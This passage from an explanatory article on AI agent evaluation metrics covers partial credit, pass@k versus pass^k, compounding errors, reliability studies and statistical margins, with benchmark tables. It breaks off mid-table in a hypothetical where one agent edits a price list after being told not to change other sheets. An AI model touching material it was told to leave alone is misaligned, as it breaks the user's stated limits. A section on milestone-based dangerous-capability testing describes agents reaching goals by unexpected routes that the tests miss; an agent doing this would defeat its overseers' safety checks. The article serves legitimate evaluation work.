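Unequal difficulty can raise or lower P while q stays the same. If one of the five changes succeeds half the time and the others always succeed, q is still 90% but P is only 50%, even though the subtasks are independent. If half the tasks are easy enough that every subtask succeeds, and subtasks in the other half succeed 80% of the time, q is also 90% but P is 66%.

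When tasks differ in length, the upper limit holds if the subtask pass rate is the average share of subtasks passed per trial. The lower limit holds if the rate is calculated by pooling the subtasks from all trials, with n as the mean length.

In general, the average credit of a failed trial, which was 26% for the best agent in *The Agent Company*, is

$$c=\frac{q-P}{1-P}$$

### SheetRM

SheetRM's tasks have 5.13 subtasks on average. The next table shows the subtask and task rates that Chen and colleagues published. Its last two columns are calculated from these averages with the formulas for independent subtasks and for the credit of failed tasks.

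| Agent | Subtasks completed | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if independent | Average credit of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheetAgent, GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 31.2% | 16% | 56% |
| SheetAgent, GPT-4 | 77.0% | 44.8% | 26% | 58% |
| SheetAgent, GPT-4o | 79.8% | 46.1% | 31% | 63% |
| SheetAgent, o1 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 67% |
| SheetAgent, GPT-3.5, no Informer | 65.8% | 13.2% | 12% | 61% |
| OS-Copilot, GPT-4 | 56.6% | 20.5% | 5% | 45% |

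The complete SheetAgent passes more tasks than we would predict by treating subtasks as independent, whichever model it uses. One reason is that the tasks differ in length. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each subtask, independently of the others, it passes 49% of tasks with two subtasks and 6% of tasks with eight. With equal numbers of each, it passes 27% overall, compared with 17% if every task had five subtasks.

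Length can't explain the whole difference. SheetRM tasks have between 2 and 10 subtasks, and length would explain the most if every task had either 2 or 10, in the proportions that give a mean of 5.13. With the same subtask pass rate at both lengths, SheetAgent would pass 31% of tasks with GPT-3.5, 39% with GPT-4 and 57% with o1. The actual rates with GPT-4 and o1 are about six points higher. Most SheetRM tasks have 3 to 7 subtasks, so length should have a much smaller effect than in this extreme case.

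Failures must therefore cluster in the same tasks, as happens when several subtasks depend on the same earlier result. Long tasks may also be harder in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that both the share of completed subtasks and the pass rate were lower for tasks with 8–10 subtasks than for tasks with 2–4.

The row without the Informer shows that failures spread across many tasks can lower the pass rate much more than the subtask rate. The Informer is a component of SheetAgent that queries the workbook and gives the model the rows relevant to its next step. Removing it lowered the subtask rate by only 4 points but the pass rate by 18. Chen and colleagues had asked for every task to include at least one subtask that requires reasoning about the sheet's contents, such as finding the database books. If the agent fails one more such subtask in 18% of tasks, and tasks average 5.13 subtasks,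 the pooled subtask rate falls by 18/5.13, or 3.5 points, which is close to the actual drop. A developer who looked only at the subtask rate might have concluded that the Informer added little.

### OSWORLD 2.0

The gap between subtask and full-task success rates is especially wide in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in June by XLANG Lab and its collaborators. It has 108 tasks on a real desktop computer, with programs such as LibreOffice and copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. A skilled person would need about 1.6 hours for the median task. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the reimbursement policy, matching receipts to bank charges, finding employee details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. It can ask a simulated user if evidence is missing.

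Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, and the grader applies them to the final state in any order. Epoch AI notes that the checkpoints have different weights. Most are programs that examine files or application data, and language-model grading determines 11.5% of the total score. Two people independently solved each task before the researchers accepted it, and the researchers used trial runs by agents to look for false passes and false fails.

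Agents had up to 500 steps per task. In the "batched" runs, they could take several actions in one step. The last column is again calculated from the published averages.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Partial score | Average credit of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
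| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

The best agent thus earned less than half the credit on the tasks it failed, and more than a third of its partial score came from the tasks it completed.

The formula for independent subtasks predicts far too low a pass rate here. With 27.25 equally hard, independent checkpoints, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would pass fewer than one task in ten million. To pass 20.6% of tasks, it would need to meet about 94% of checkpoints. Real checkpoints depend heavily on each other. For example, an agent that never submits the expense claim fails every check on the submitted form.

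Models can also reach the same partial score with very different results on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both had partial scores of about 49%, but in the researchers' analysis of individual runs, Opus scored zero on 31% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 19%. Opus must therefore have averaged a higher score on the tasks where it made some progress. Letting Opus batch its actions barely changed its partial score but raised its pass rate by over four points.

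The paper concludes that extra inference mostly leads to partial progress. Its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't support this very well. Opus used about six times as many output tokens, and its partial score was 5.3 points higher, but its pass rate was 7.6 points higher. The two are also different models, so the extra tokens may not have caused these differences.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison passed more than 10% of the 137–163 minute tasks, and none passed any task longer than 163 minutes. Partial scores on these longest tasks remained high even though no model completed one.

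Short tasks weren't necessarily easy either. The agents had an average partial score above 0.7 on only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, and below 0.3 on 44% of them. In one task, the agent has to close a pop-up that moves around a booking page. A person can do this easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

### Newer scores

Steel, which maintains leaderboards for AI agents, lists later results on *OSWORLD 2.0*. It gives both rates for some agents, so readers can also calculate the average credit those agents earned on failed tasks.

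| Agent | Who ran it | Tasks passed | Partial score | Average credit of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |

These agents finish more tasks than the June agents, and they get further on the tasks they don't finish. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the benchmark's August release changed some tasks and grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its run of Fable 5.1.

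Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5 but passed fewer tasks than either, so the order of the three depends on which measure is used. Steel and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* rank agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the pass rate.

Some developers publish only one of the rates. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Steel, this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so the full-task pass rate could be anywhere from 0 to 72.6%.

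### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, the agent finishes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the number of steps the agent can take before its success rate falls to s:

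$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can matter much more than they seem to.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Raising the subtask success rate by less than one percentage point can make the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, ten times as long. But a user who needs 90% success can only give the agent tasks about 15% as long as that horizon.

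Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary in which each word had a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers judged each update separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not cause later updates to be marked wrong.

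The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

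To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the longer text the model had to process. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reason before answering were unaffected. Those models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, 432.

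The two causes of falling accuracy have different effects on the pass rate. The probability of getting every step right is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

where each factor is the probability of getting that step right after getting all the previous ones right. Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it doesn't change any of these factors. It lowers the share of correct steps in runs that have already gone wrong. The decline that occurs even with an error-free history does lower the factors, and with them the pass rate.

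This assumes that the agent can't repair its errors. Agents that work with files and programs often can. When they can, self-conditioning could also lower the pass rate by making repairs less likely. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* rarely tried to repair their errors, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of their activity.

### Can correlated errors explain a faster decline?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran each task three times with each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 trials. With the simpler harness, the average pass rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5–30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30–120 minutes and 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

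The predicted success rates for longer tasks treat a medium task as two short ones in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so it was predicted to pass 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long ones, but it passed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a prediction of 28.6%.

Khanal and colleagues describe the decline as faster than geometric, but the same calculation for all ten models gives mixed results. Six models fall below the prediction on medium tasks. Only two do on long tasks, and one of these, GLM-4.5 Air, falls below it by less than its margin of error. The exponents are also rough. By the benchmark's time ranges, a long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one, and an exponent of six would predict much lower success rates. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a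 person 45–60 minutes need only 4–8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15–25.

For the cases where success did fall faster than predicted, Khanal and colleagues suggest that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. Correlation alone would have the opposite effect. Consider a task with two steps, where the agent gets the first step right 90% of the time:

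| Second step after a success | Second step after an error | Second step on average | Both steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 45% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 72% |

In the second row, errors are correlated, which raises the chance of getting both steps right even though each step still has an average success rate of 90%. The same clustering of errors raised the pass rate on SheetRM. In the third row, the agent does worse after an error and no better after a success. The pass rate stays at 81% because trials with an error in the first step had already failed. The pass rate falls below the prediction only in the last row, where the second step is harder even after a success.

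If success falls faster than geometrically, either later steps must be less likely to succeed even when every earlier step succeeded, or longer tasks must contain harder steps from the start. Persistent errors could contribute, but only if the agent repaired errors less often in long tasks than in short ones. The benchmark provides some evidence of harder steps. Its designers ordered the three to six subtasks of each task from easiest to hardest, yet the share of trials in which GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the easiest subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that long tasks are harder to start. Their harness also ended any trial that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

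### Estimating rare successes from milestones

If an agent almost never completes a task, estimating its pass rate directly takes very many trials. Suppose a task has four milestones that the agent must pass in order, and it passes each with a probability of 10% after passing the previous ones. Its pass rate is 1 in 10,000, so 400 full trials would probably all fail. The evaluator could instead run 100 trials from the start of the task and 100 from a prepared state after each of the first three milestones, measure how often the agent passes the next milestone, and multiply the four success rates to estimate the full-task pass rate.

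Phuong and colleagues used this milestone method in 2024 to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources without human help. The method uses trials efficiently because each milestone gets the same number of attempts, even one the agent would rarely reach on its own.

The product of the milestone pass rates equals the real pass rate only if there is no other way to succeed and the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach on its own. Agents often find a different route, complete milestones in another order, or guess the result of a step they could not carry out. Suppose an agent passes the first of two milestones 20% of the time and then the second 50% of the time, for a product of 10%. If it also completes the task in 12.5% of the trials where it misses the first milestone, its real pass rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 20%. The milestone method would understate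 the real rate by half, which is a serious mistake when the purpose is to rule out a danger.

Starting the agent from a prepared state can also bias the estimate. If a person writes a tidy solution to the first milestone, the agent may find the second easier than it would after its own messy work. The second may also be harder, because the agent has to understand someone else's files.

Sometimes every trial fails, even from the prepared states. In October, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what such a record can certify about an agent that gets many attempts. Their answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it only needs enough successes in total. With k milestones, B attempts and a small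 success probability p for each attempt, the chance of completing the task is roughly

$$Bp^k\ \text{(failure erases everything)}\qquad\qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}\ \text{(progress is kept)}$$

Here an attempt means one try at one milestone. With four milestones, 20 attempts and a success probability of p = 1% per attempt, the probability of completing the full task is about 1 in 6 million if a failure erases all progress and 1 in 23,000 if progress is kept.

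Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials at each of four milestones and all 40 fail. The agent's success rate could still be as high as 8.8% at every milestone, since an agent with that rate would fail all 40 trials 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰). If each failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task in B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If progress is kept, the agent needs four successes that need not be consecutive, and at 8.8% per attempt the chance of getting them exceeds 1% from the eleventh attempt. The evaluator can therefore be 97.5% confident that the risk of completion is at most 1% over 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but over only 10 attempts if progress is kept.

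Both certificates require that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. They also require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests can't check it.

A limit on the average chance would not be enough. Suppose an agent finds a working method in 10% of its campaigns and then succeeds at everything, but fails at everything in the other 90%. If it were tested on two milestones separately, each from a fresh start, it would have a 10% success rate on each. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the agent completes the whole task in 10% of campaigns.

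## Repeating trials to measure reliability

An agent with a pass rate of 50% may solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it may solve every task in half of its attempts. With one trial per task, both kinds of agent pass about half of the tasks and look the same. Four trials per task separate them:

| Agent | Mean pass rate | pass@4 (at least one success) | pass^4 (four successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
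| Steady: always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic: solves every task half the time | 50% | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% | 0.5⁴ = 6% |

Users of the steady agent can learn which tasks to give it. Users of the erratic agent have to check everything it does.

The other two metrics have the same problem. An execution success rate of 90% could mean the agent's code always crashes on one task in ten, or that it crashes in one trial in ten on every task. Subtask scores can also vary widely between runs, even though each averages several checks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business web applications, Qwen scored 0.80 in the first of three runs and 0.10 in the last. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Either model could look much better than the other, depending on which run the evaluator reported.

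### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task. As in the Codex paper's formula, pass@k is 1 minus the share of all possible choices of k trials that contain only failures. Pass^k is the share that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

There are 120 ways to choose three of ten trials. If the agent completes the bookseller's workbook in seven of the ten, one choice contains only failures and 35 contain only successes. Pass@3 is therefore 119/120, or 99%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

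Cubing the success rate would give 0.7³, or 34%, but this overestimates pass^3 on average. The measured success rate varies by chance, and lucky results raise the cube more than unlucky ones lower it. The formula with combinations is unbiased, but it needs at least k trials.

The evaluator has to apply the formulas to each task and then average over tasks, because a benchmark's average pass rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, which passes three trials in a row 42% of the time (0.75³). This is right for a single task, or if every task has the same success rate. But an agent that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75% per trial, and its pass^3 is 75%.

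Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent used DeepSWE-preview, a coding model (not the similarly named benchmark). The table compares this agent's results with what a steady or an erratic agent would get at the same mean pass rate.

| Agent | Mean pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
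|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Steady agent | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Erratic agent | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

### When each measure is useful

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can make several attempts and easily pick out a good one. When every attempt has to succeed, pass^k is the better measure. If the bookseller needs the same workbook every month, the relevant figure for a year is pass^12. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting all twelve right.

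Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that a large enough k makes almost any agent look good. He compares it to rolling a twenty-sided die and hoping for one particular number. The chance of success is 5% per roll, but pass@25 is 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%. People are not usually satisfied with one good result in ten tries. They also often need several steps in a row to work, so their chance of success shrinks with each step.

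Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop. If an agent succeeds half the time, giving it four independent attempts cuts the failure rate from 50% to 6%, for at most four times the cost. This approach can work for a coding agent that runs in a sandbox and has good tests. It doesn't suit an agent that issues refunds, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone checks it.

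The grader's reliability matters more as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose an agent never solves a task, but the grader has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each attempt. The agent's measured pass@10 would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and anyone who relied on the grader to choose an attempt would get an incorrect result.

The two measures can rank agents differently. In October, *Think Before You Act* reported three runs per task on 114 telecom troubleshooting tasks from tau2-bench. These are the results for agents without the paper's added checks:

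| Model | Solved at least once (pass@3) | Solved every time (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.2% | 57.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.8% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 11.4% |

The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores 10 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, but 11 points lower on pass^3, the share solved in all three. Even Opus 5.5 solved nearly every task at least once but failed at least one of its three attempts on a quarter of them.

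### Keeping partial credit

MaxProgressRate@k, from *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, is a version of pass@k with partial credit. It is the average, across a benchmark's tasks, of the best subgoal score in k trials. If every task has only one subgoal, it equals pass@k.

Like pass@k, it does not show how often the agent did well. The next table shows results over 20 trials of some easier airline tasks, with a language model playing an inexperienced customer.

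| Model | Average progress | MaxProgressRate@20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.49 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 and Mistral Large have the same maximum, although Mistral Large reached only about half of the subgoals in a typical trial. A maximum is also sensitive to grading errors, since one overgenerous grade among 20 is enough to raise it. (The researchers reduce this risk by running the model judge several times and taking a majority vote.)

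The paper acknowledges that the metric doesn't measure consistency, so it also plots the progress of individual trials. On one task, GPT-4o mini reached 60% of the subgoals in half of its trials and 40% in another 35% of them, which suggests that it kept failing at the same points. A simpler solution is to publish the lowest, mean and highest shares. For the three workbook trials, these are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

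### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability needs its own measurements because a mean success rate leaves most of it out. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study measures it |
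|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same results, actions and costs on repeated runs | five runs of every task |
| Robustness | tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | whether the agent knows when it has failed | the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how badly | a language model reviews the transcript |

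They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and the study averages this over all T tasks:

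$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if the agent passes it in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it passes in four or one, and 0.04 if it passes in three or two. The steady agent from the start of this section would score 1. The erratic agent should score 0, but with only five runs it would average 0.2, because five coin tosses often come out 4–1 or 5–0. This gap shrinks with more runs, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

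Outcome consistency can also fall while an agent improves. An agent that fails every task has a perfect consistency of 1. If it improves until it solves every task half the time, its true consistency drops to 0, and if it solves every task 90% of the time, its consistency is still only 0.64. Pass^4 rises throughout, from 0% to 6% and then 66%. Outcome consistency can therefore be interpreted only alongside the pass rate.

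For the fault test, the researchers reran the tasks with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool or API call. The faults included time-outs, server errors, rate limits and incomplete data. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.90. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1.

This test may have been quite mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults, or 2.1% of all calls. About two-thirds of trials with 20 calls would contain no visible error.

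Rabanser and colleagues mainly found that reliability improved less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They leave safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. However, outcome consistency stayed low, and many models still did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

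The researchers argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, even though an agent with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one agent harness per benchmark, and that setting the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's output) to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so the formula in the conference version is the one to use.

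*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies four of the framework's metrics to five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent on CORE-Bench, and argues that a benchmark can remain useful after accuracy no longer distinguishes the best agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds two dimensions to the framework: whether people can detect, stop and reverse failures, and whether they can audit and constrain the agent's decisions. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the judge and the running time.

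### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that users might give an agent, and another selection would produce a different score. If each of N tasks gets one trial and the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error for a pass rate P is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N}}$$

| Result | Tasks | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheetCopilot with GPT-4 | 20 | 55.0% | ±22 points |
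| Claude Opus 4.8 on *OSWORLD 2.0* | 108 | 20.6% | ±8 points |
| SheetAgent with GPT-3.5 on SheetRM | 317 | 31.2% | ±5 points |

The formula fails when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes 20 of 20 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although an agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. A Wilson interval, which most statistics packages can calculate, works better for such results.

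Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 30 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points, so a test of this size can detect only large effects.

More trials per task reduce only part of the error. With K trials of each task, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{variance between tasks}+\frac{\text{mean variance within tasks}}{K}\right)$$

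For the steady agent, all the variance is between tasks. For the erratic agent, it is all within them. On 100 tasks, their margins are:

| Agent | 1 trial per task | 10 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| Erratic | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |

Repeated trials show that the steady agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, but only adding tasks can make the estimate of its pass rate more precise. The intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting this measure for agents and uses up to 64 trials per question to show how much results vary.

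If an evaluator only wants to know how an agent does on one fixed set of tasks, only the variation between runs makes the score uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found that the highest and lowest scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A published gain of two or three points from single runs could therefore be due to chance.

Scores still varied between runs with the temperature set to zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview's mean pass rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

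They recommend several runs per task and a power analysis to decide how many. For example, if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, each agent needs

$$\frac{2\times1.5^2\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{2^2}\approx 9\ \text{runs}$$

Pass^k can be noisier than the mean. *Think Before You Act* reports two sets of GPT-4.1 runs on 50 airline tasks. The mean pass rates were 52.0% and 53.3%, but pass^3 was 36% in one set and 42% in the other. With three runs per task, a single run changing from pass to fail can lower pass^3 by two percentage points, because the whole task no longer counts.

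### Subtasks are not independent observations

SheetRM has 1,625 subtasks, and SheetAgent with GPT-3.5 completed 69.8% of them. The margin of error is ±2.2 points if the subtasks are independent, but they belong to only 317 tasks. An agent that misreads a workbook may fail several subtasks for that one reason, so the later failures add little new information.

If tasks have m subtasks each and the correlation between subtasks of the same task is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

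$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

| Correlation within tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent subtasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,625 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | about 730 | ±3.3 points |
| 1 | 5.1 | 317 | ±5.1 points |

The evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation. For the macro average, the evaluator calculates the share of completed subtasks for each task and divides the standard deviation of the 317 shares by √317. For the pooled rate, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the rate each time and measures how much it varies.

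Tasks can also form clusters. The SheetRM tasks come from 41 workbooks, about eight per workbook. If results for the same workbook have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error for the 31.2% pass rate grows from 5.1 to about 6.6 points. In that case, the bootstrap should resample whole workbooks. Similarly, when trials are repeated, it should resample whole tasks with all their trials, because five trials of each of 100 tasks don't give 500 independent results.

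### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, many tasks are easy or hard for both. Comparing the agents task by task removes this shared difficulty. Suppose agents X and Y each attempt 100 tasks once:

| | Y passes | Y fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| X fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

X leads by 10 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin for this difference would be ±13.7 points, and the lead could easily be chance. With the same tasks, only the 20 on which the agents disagree matter, and the margin is

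$$\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{15+5-(15-5)^2/100}}{100}=\pm 8.5\ \text{points}$$

McNemar's test gives a probability of about 4% for a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 if each disagreement were decided by a coin toss. This is moderate evidence that X is better.

With repeated trials, the evaluator can compare how often each agent passes each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to tasks that an agent solves consistently in one setting but not in the other, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task. The Wilcoxon test can also detect smaller changes, such as a rise from one success to three. The evaluator can also take the difference between the two agents' subtask scores on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences.

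### Noise from infrastructure

The computing resources available during an evaluation can also change its results. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allocations, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes that weren't the agent's fault. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve with less. Repeating trials on the same servers doesn't reduce this error, because every trial has the same limits.

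Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set its time and resource limits. Its developers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version also fixes some tasks and drops those that had become too easy. It has fewer time-outs and errors than version 3.0.

Infrastructure problems can also make tasks unusable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models for this reason. If an agent solves 334 of the 477, its score is 70.0%, but its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks it would solve.

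In customer-service tests, the simulated customer is also part of the environment. In *Think Before You Act*, the GPT-4.1 agent had a pass^3 of 36% on the airline tasks when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 26% when gpt-oss-120b did. Some of this difference may be chance, but evaluators should use the same simulated customer for every agent they compare and name the customer's model when they publish the score.

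## What the metrics show about following instructions

In *SheetAgent*, Chen and colleagues treat the subtask pass rate as a measure of how well an agent follows instructions. This is reasonable because every subtask is something the user asked for, so an agent that leaves out a requested chart or stops after three of five changes gets a lower score.

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures on SheetRM into five categories by cause, only one of which was "failure to follow instructions". It covers runs in which the agent stopped early, did only some of the subtasks or used a colour the user had not requested. Such runs made up 32.4% of the failures of Llama 3 8B and 37.5% of those of Qwen 14B, two small open models. GPT-4 failed mainly for other reasons, such as inaccurate database queries (29.6%) and incorrect function calls (28.3%). In most of the query errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model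 had understood the task but written a query that did not do what the task required. For example, a query for books on office software might search for Excel and PowerPoint but leave out Word.

Even some failures in the instruction category had another cause. Many of Llama's solutions, for example, were incomplete largely because the model could process only 8,000 tokens. SheetAgent completed more subtasks with o1 than with GPT-3.5, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from following the request more closely and how much from writing better code.

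### Adding a prohibition

Suppose the bookseller adds "Do not change the other sheets" to the request. The workbook also contains a price list and a customer list, and the agent may create a new sheet for the pivot table. Three agents try the task. The last column shows their scores if the evaluator adds this instruction to the checklist as a sixth item.

| Agent | Requested changes made | Other sheets unchanged | Average of six checks |
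|---|---|---|---|
| P makes every change but also edits the price list | 5 of 5 | no | 83% |
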